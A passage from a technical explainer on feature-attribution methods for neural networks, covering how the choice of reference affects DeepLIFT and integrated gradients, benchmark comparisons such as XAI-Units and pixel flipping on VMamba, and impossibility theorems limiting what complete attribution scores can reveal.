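The minimum is 0 at both references but 5 at their average, so the scores in the last two rows account for changes in opposite directions. In general, scores averaged over several references add up to the output minus the *average output over the references*, while scores against the averaged reference add up to the output minus the *output at the average reference*. The two totals are equal for a linear model but usually differ for a network.

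An averaged reference may also resemble none of the inputs used to make it. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that objects appear in different places in different photographs, so the average photograph is often close to a uniform colour. Like any uniform reference, it gives little or no attribution to pixels near that colour. Similarly, the average of many shuffled copies of a DNA sequence has nearly the same mixture of letters at every position, which is close to the background-frequency reference. Averaging the scores from the separate copies instead means that the network processes only real letters.

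Averaged scores can hide disagreement between references. In the table, x₁ raised the output compared with one reference and lowered it compared with the other, so its average score of 1 describes neither comparison.

Averaging also multiplies the computation. Recent work on DNA typically uses 10 or 20 shuffles per sequence. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20, and *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses 10. The plant study shuffles only the known letters and leaves masked stretches unchanged, so those stretches score zero.

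### Eight references on 1,000 images

Kakati and Puhan measured how much the choice of reference changes MambaLIFT's explanations of VMamba. They explained the same predictions for 1,000 images with eight references and compared each set of maps with the maps produced using a uniform image of the average colour as the reference. The overlap column gives the area shared by the highest-ranked tenths of two maps, divided by the area they cover together. Two random maps would score about 0.05.

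| Reference | Average change in the logit | Rank correlation with mean colour | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Slight blur (5 pixels) | 5.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Medium blur (10 pixels) | 7.76 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Strong blur (20 pixels) | 8.53 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
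| Scores averaged over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

All eight satisfy completeness. The totals to divide for mean colour, black, white and noise are within about 0.06 of one another, but their maps are very different. The same happens in the minimum example, where three references each had a total of 3. The slight blur has a much smaller total, presumably because the network can still recognise much of the image.

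These differences are much larger than those between the complete three-factor rules on the same network, where the correlation with the direct rule never fell below 0.82. The comparison is rough because the settings weren't identical, but it suggests that someone using DeepLIFT on images should consider the reference before the details of a local rule.

The reference also changes how credit is divided inside the network. The carried memory received 30% of the credit with noise references, 10% with mean colour and 56% with a strong blur.

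None of this shows which map is best, since mean colour was only a point of comparison. Kakati and Puhan chose between three of the references with a test that replaces pixels in order of their scores and measures the effect on the logit. Four noise images did best in their final configuration, scoring 4.10, against 3.75 for mean colour and 3.74 for a strong blur. Integrated gradients was far more sensitive to the reference, scoring 2.52 with noise and 0.32 with mean colour. The test replaced pixels with the mean colour, so using the test's replacement colour as the reference doesn't guarantee a good result.

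### Real data or a neutral input

A uniform grey image is not a realistic input for an animal classifier. If a reference is far from anything in the training data, the network's response to it may be arbitrary, and the attribution scores depend on that response. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* therefore argues for drawing references from the training data, so that a missing pixel is represented by the range of values that pixels actually take.

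This argument is especially strong for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, which runs the network only on the reference and the actual input. If both are real, the network never processes an artificial input. Integrated gradients also runs the network on blends of the two, and a blend of two real photographs looks like a double exposure.

A reference taken from real data contains evidence of its own. If the reference for a photograph of a cat is a photograph of a dog, the scores for "cat" reflect both what the cat photograph contains and what the dog photograph lacks. Mamalakis and his co-authors recommend a reference without information for classification, so that the scores depend only on the input. They see less need for such a reference when a model predicts a quantity, where different informative references can answer different useful questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*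 (2026) notes that systems like the weather have no obvious "null" state, so an average for the time of year, a standard forecast or another simulation could each be the right comparison.

Sometimes the user wants an explanation that contrasts the input with a particular class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the reference to explain why a classifier finds a tumour in a microscope slide. The dataset average would have been biased toward the more common class.

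Neutral inputs are also hard to find. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied the values researchers use to replace pixels when they test attributions, which raises the same problem. They wanted replacements that remove information without producing images unlike the training data, but none of the common options did both well. When they filled an entire image with the replacement, the network still confidently predicted a class in most cases. A network may assign a class to a black or noisy image that means nothing to a person, so it is worth checking the network's output for the reference before trusting the scores.

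Some researchers define neutrality by the network's output instead. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) looks for a reference on the decision boundary, where classes are tied. *FRInGe* (2026), a variant of integrated gradients, similarly defines its reference through the predicted probabilities. But many inputs can have the same neutral output, and the choice among them can change the attribution. Three references for min(3, 5) had the same output but gave three different splits. Morasso and colleagues therefore add a criterion for choosing one boundary point for each input, but they tested it only on synthetic data.

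A compromise is to use a real example near the classifier's decision threshold as the reference. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, on models that detect attacks in network traffic. A record of all zeros is impossible in that setting because it belongs to no protocol, so they replaced it with a training record close to the threshold.

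The new reference had mixed effects on how well the scores predicted the result of replacing important features with their averages. The average correlation rose slightly for DeepLIFT, from 0.51 to 0.54, but fell for integrated gradients, from 0.57 to 0.43. When an attacker altered the input and a program then repaired any impossible values, these two methods with the new reference gave the most stable explanations of the eight configurations tested. Their feature rankings also had correlations above 0.9 with each other on three of the four datasets. Since both methods used the same network and the same rule for choosing the reference, that agreement is weak evidence that either ranking is right.

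## How the rules perform when tested

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real photograph, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some build networks simple enough that they can work out the correct scores by hand, as in the LSTM arithmetic task. Others remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how far the output falls, as in the digit-erasing and DeltaTrace experiments. Still others scramble part of the network and check that the scores change.

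Testing a method against a known answer depends on someone's definition of a correct split. Removing inputs works on real networks, but it mostly tests how the method ranks the inputs, not the sizes of their scores. Scrambling the network's weights can expose a method that ignores part of the network, but a method can pass this test and still divide credit badly, as gradient × input does.

### Networks with known answers

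In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each isolate one behaviour, and paired each network with data and a formula for the expected scores. They used Captum's methods, so DeepLIFT here means the Rescale rule. They estimated Shapley values by sampling, but didn't test RevealCancel or DeepSHAP. The table gives the mean squared error on the hand-built networks.

| Behaviour | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Sampled Shapley values |
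|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| One input changes another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
| An input matters when it is zero | 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Logical AND | 0 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 0 | 0 | 3.29 | 0.010 |

DeepLIFT's only error in this table is on cancellation. An example is y = ReLU(x − c) with a reference of zeros, where x rises to 5 and c to 6. The output stays at 0, and Rescale and integrated gradients give both inputs 0. The expected scores in *XAI-Units* are 5 and −5, because the formula adds x first and c second. The Shapley value averages both orders and gives 2.5 and −2.5, as RevealCancel would. The Shapley value's squared error here is a quarter of Rescale's, which is roughly the ratio in the table.

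The third row uses the opposite order. Suppose x has a weight of 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1. With x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The formula adds c first, while x is still 0 and c has no effect, so x gets all 6. The Shapley values are 4 for x and 2 for c. A method that averages over orders can't match both formulas, so the Shapley value's errors in these two rows come at least partly from the benchmark's conventions.

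The logic tests are easier to pass than they look. Every input is −1 or 1, and the expected answer divides the change in output equally among the inputs that changed. Because those inputs all changed by the same amount, any rule that satisfies completeness and symmetry and gives unchanged inputs zero credit will produce that answer. Rescale and the Shapley value differed on min(5, 3) because the inputs had different sizes.

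In their test for zero values, Lee and colleagues want a method to give some credit to a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0 in a medical model. But their formula for the expected score resets each input to 0 and measures the change, so an input that is already 0 has an expected score of 0.

Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on ordinary trained networks with three hidden layers. On cancellation, the errors were 0.061 for DeepLIFT, 0.060 for integrated gradients and 0.068 for sampled Shapley values, so the Shapley value lost its advantage. They suspect that training spreads a conflict over several units, which makes it less likely that all the relevant gradients are zero. The trained networks also computed the intended function imperfectly, which may have caused some of the error.

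A separate test measured how much a tiny change in the input changed the scores. On the trained networks, the result was 97 for gradient × input, about 18 for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and 1.0 for sampled Shapley values. This agrees with the earlier argument that Shapley values can't jump if the function is continuous.

Dejl and colleagues argue that RevealCancel gives cancelled inputs too little credit. They report that their own method, CAFE, was the most accurate on synthetic networks with conflicts. Three of them also worked on *XAI-Units*, whose cancellation formula gives the inputs their full opposing effects, so the two tests aren't independent evidence against the Shapley split.

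### Removing inputs from real networks

Ancona and colleagues proposed a family of removal tests called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if the scores of any n inputs add up to the drop in output when those inputs are all set to zero. If n is the total number of inputs and the reference is zero, this is completeness. If n is 1, each input's score must equal the effect of removing that input alone.

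The Shapley values for min(3, 5) are 1.5 and 1.5. They pass the test for n = 2 because they sum to the output, 3, but fail for n = 1 because removing either input lowers the output by 3, not 1.5. One number per input isn't enough to describe how the inputs interact, and Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they studied can pass for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

They therefore measured how close each method came. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of inputs and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the drop in output, averaging over about 1,000 examples per dataset. The networks classified digits, small photographs, ImageNet images and film reviews.

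One-at-a-time removal best predicted the effect of removing very small sets of inputs, as its definition suggests, but its correlation fell as the sets grew. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients better predicted the effect of removing many inputs together. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of the effect wrong. On a shallow network for film reviews, every method did almost equally well, because each word contributed nearly independently.

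One reason to treat Rescale as a fast substitute for integrated gradients was that the two methods agreed closely except on the LSTM. The trained networks in *XAI-Units* support the same conclusion for simple architectures, since the two methods' errors never differed by more than 0.006 on the six behaviours in the table.

The results are more complicated on VMamba, the image model with three-factor products. Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT by *pixel flipping*. They replaced pixels in steps of 10%, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the predicted class's logit. A larger area means the ranking better separates influential pixels from unimportant ones. They tuned the methods on one set of 1,000 images and tested them on another, using a smaller model (VMamba-T) and a larger one (VMamba-B). In the main test, they replaced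 pixels with the mean colour.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, same references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was statistically significant on both models, but it nearly vanished when blurred pixels replaced the originals. With blurring, the 95% interval for the lead was 0.003 to 0.118 on VMamba-T and −0.029 to 0.087 on VMamba-B. By Kakati and Puhan's preset criteria, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and equivalent to it on VMamba-B. MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients was about 1 or more with both replacements.

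Much of that lead comes from a rule for convolutions, not from the rules for products. The Linear rule would give each input to a convolution its exact term. MambaLIFT instead multiplies the terms that moved in the same direction as the output by 1 + γ, then rescales all the terms to restore the total, which shrinks large terms that cancel. For example, if one input adds 5 to a convolution's output and another subtracts 3, the Linear rule gives 5 and −3. With γ = 0.15, MambaLIFT changes the terms to 5.75 and −3, then rescales them to 4.18 and −2.18 so that they sum to 2.

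On the tuning images, MambaLIFT with the noise references scored 2.79 under the Linear rule (γ = 0) and 4.10 with γ = 0.15. MambaLRP, which uses a similar rule, rose from 1.89 to 3.79 with the same change in γ. The reference-based rules therefore gave an advantage of 0.90 over MambaLRP at γ = 0, but only 0.31 after tuning. Integrated gradients scored 2.52.

Completeness doesn't explain the ranking either. MambaLRP's scores are meant to add up to the logit, but they missed it by a median of 31% on VMamba-T and 19% on VMamba-B, partly because biases absorb some of the relevance. MambaLRP still performed nearly as well as MambaLIFT. The test also ranks pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so a method could get every sign wrong without doing worse.

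### Rules that ignore the later layers

A network's last layer determines which class it predicts, so scrambling that layer should change the explanation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that many backward rules fail this test.

They trace the failure to rules that pass back only non-negative shares. Under z⁺, an LRP rule, each unit divides its relevance among the inputs that increased its value and ignores those that decreased it. In an example with two units per layer, the first unit always passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% and 60%. The table tracks a relevance of 1 starting at either output.

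| Layers passed | Start at the first output | Start at the second output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 5 | 57.2%, 42.8% | 57.0%, 43.0% |

After five layers, the starting point has little effect on the attribution map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a *rank-1* matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same one. The last layer can then change only the overall scale or sign of the map. On one photograph, an LRP rule that uses such products gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

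The tests used a small network and two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test replaced the relevance at the output with two random vectors, passed each backward through the network, and compared the directions of the results. Under nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed all of Sixt and colleagues' tests. It tracks positive and negative contributions, and a negative weight turns one into the other. When they removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, it converged like the other rules. This result supports their explanation more strongly than DeepLIFT's success alone, because the two versions are otherwise so similar.

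The γ rule for convolutions slightly resembles the rules that failed. As γ grows, it gives almost all the credit to terms that moved in the same direction as the output, and the shares become non-negative. A γ of 0.15 is far from that limit, but the pixel-flipping gains don't justify increasing γ indefinitely.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading the maps that fail these tests as pictures of the input information a network uses, rather than as scores for its inputs. Read this way, the maps can be informative, but they don't divide credit for the output among the inputs.

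### Checking the code

Programming errors can also produce wrong scores. Kakati and Puhan checked completeness at 138 points inside VMamba-T and 194 inside VMamba-B. In double-precision arithmetic, the largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

Another check was whether the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient as the reference approaches the input, a property called the *gradient limit*. This check requires the Linear rule for convolutions, because with γ above zero the split differs from the Linear rule's however close the reference is to the input.

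Four faults were planted to test the checks themselves: the wrong SiLU derivative described earlier, swapped scan directions, the omission of two of the paths that carry content, and lower precision in part of the backward pass. Together the checks caught all four, including the SiLU derivative, which had passed the completeness check.

Tests with known answers can also expose software mistakes. One *XAI-Units* network has inputs that add the same amount to every logit, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should score 0. On the hand-built version, most methods had an error of 0, but Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to the correction that subtracts an input's average contribution across classes. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend it for logits, but Captum applied it to probabilities and left it out for logits. Explaining the logits instead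 of the probabilities reduced the error to 0.99, and adding the correction to the logit explanations reduced it to 0.

Mistakes and numerical differences in a rule carry over to methods built on it. When Koenen and Wright compared their package with others, the discrepancies they found for Rescale on image data also appeared in DeepSHAP.

### Credit and the effect of an intervention

The checks on MambaLIFT show that its code follows its rules, but not that a mechanism's credit predicts the effect of resetting that mechanism to its reference values. The table extends the earlier results on new content and carried memory to the other mechanisms Kakati and Puhan tested. It gives the range of rank correlations across noise, mean-colour and blurred references, mostly within individual blocks of the network.

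| Mechanism | Correlation between credit and effect |
|---|---|
| New content entering the memory | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| The whole state-space branch | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Content that bypasses the memory | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| The three selection variables together | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| Carried memory, one block at a time | −0.11 to −0.03 |
| Carried memory, all blocks at once | 0.42 to 0.45 |

The last row looks better, but the credit given to the carried memory doesn't match the effect of resetting it. With a blurred reference, the memory received 56% of the credit, but resetting it lowered the logit by only 15% of the change to explain. With the mean colour as the reference, it received 10% of the credit, but resetting it raised the logit by 25% of that change.

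Attribution scores can add up correctly to the change in output and still have the opposite sign from an intervention. Let y = a·b, with a going from 0 to 1 and b from −10 to 6, so the output rises from 0 to 6. Under the symmetric rule, b averages −2 over the change, so a scores −2 and b scores 8. But resetting a to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0. The signs differ because the score for a averages the effect of raising a when b is −10, which is −10, with the effect when b is 6, which is 6, while the intervention measures only the second effect.

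The effect of resetting several mechanisms together also differs from the sum of their separate effects. For the state-space branch, the difference was 0.54 to 0.93 logit units, so no set of additive scores could have matched the effects of all these interventions.

### What complete scores can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score from a complete and linear method does not, in general, imply that raising the input will raise the output, although people often read it that way.

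Two networks with a single input z are enough to see why:

A(z) = ReLU(z − 2)

B(z) = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 2)

| z | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 (actual) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

Both outputs are 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so every complete method gives z a score of 1 in both networks. The score therefore can't distinguish the networks, even though raising z from 3 to 4 raises A's output but lowers B's.

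The theorem extends this to many inputs. It considers someone who wants to know how the output responds when one input moves a short distance from its actual value, and who must choose between two possible answers using only the scores. It makes four assumptions:

1. The method is complete.
2. The method is linear in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
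3. The reference lies outside the short interval around the actual value. If there are many references, at least some must do so.
4. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for any piecewise linear behaviour.

Let *specificity* be the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour correctly, and *sensitivity* the same for the second. Then

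specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

In the worst case, the scores are no better than a coin toss, which achieves a total of 1. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. It adjusts the function somewhere between the input and the reference until the total change gives the chosen score.

The result covers integrated gradients and Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss DeepLIFT, which is not linear on every network. For example, the earlier networks f and g, which Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticize DeepLIFT, compute the same function, so a network that outputs f − g always outputs zero. A complete and linear method must give both of its inputs 0, but at (3, 1) Rescale gives them −0.5 and 0.5.

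The theorem's conclusion still holds for DeepLIFT despite this exception. The models in the proof are sums of one-input functions, and a network can compute each function in its own branch. Any set of complete local rules then gives each input exactly the change in its branch's output, whether the rule is Rescale, RevealCancel or the symmetric rule. All of these rules therefore fail on the same pairs of networks. LRP without a reference generally falls outside the theorem because its scores don't add up to a difference from reference.

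The theorem is compatible with a complete score of 1 being correct, since z did raise both A and B by 1 relative to the reference. It would be a mistake to use that score to predict the effect of the next small change. The ordinary gradient, wherever it exists, gives the right answer for a small enough change, but it fails as a measure of contribution. Sarpong and Commey describe many attribution failures as the result of using a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

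Because a worst case could be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with references for which xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and another whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These experiments didn't include DeepLIFT.

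*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the same inputs differently, so a better local rule wouldn't remove the problem.

To find out how small input changes affect a prediction, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. In their example, the question is whether a 10-pixel watermark affects the prediction of a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would have an over 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels, and would never report an effect that wasn't there. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach works for testing a few suspected inputs but not for mapping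 a whole image.
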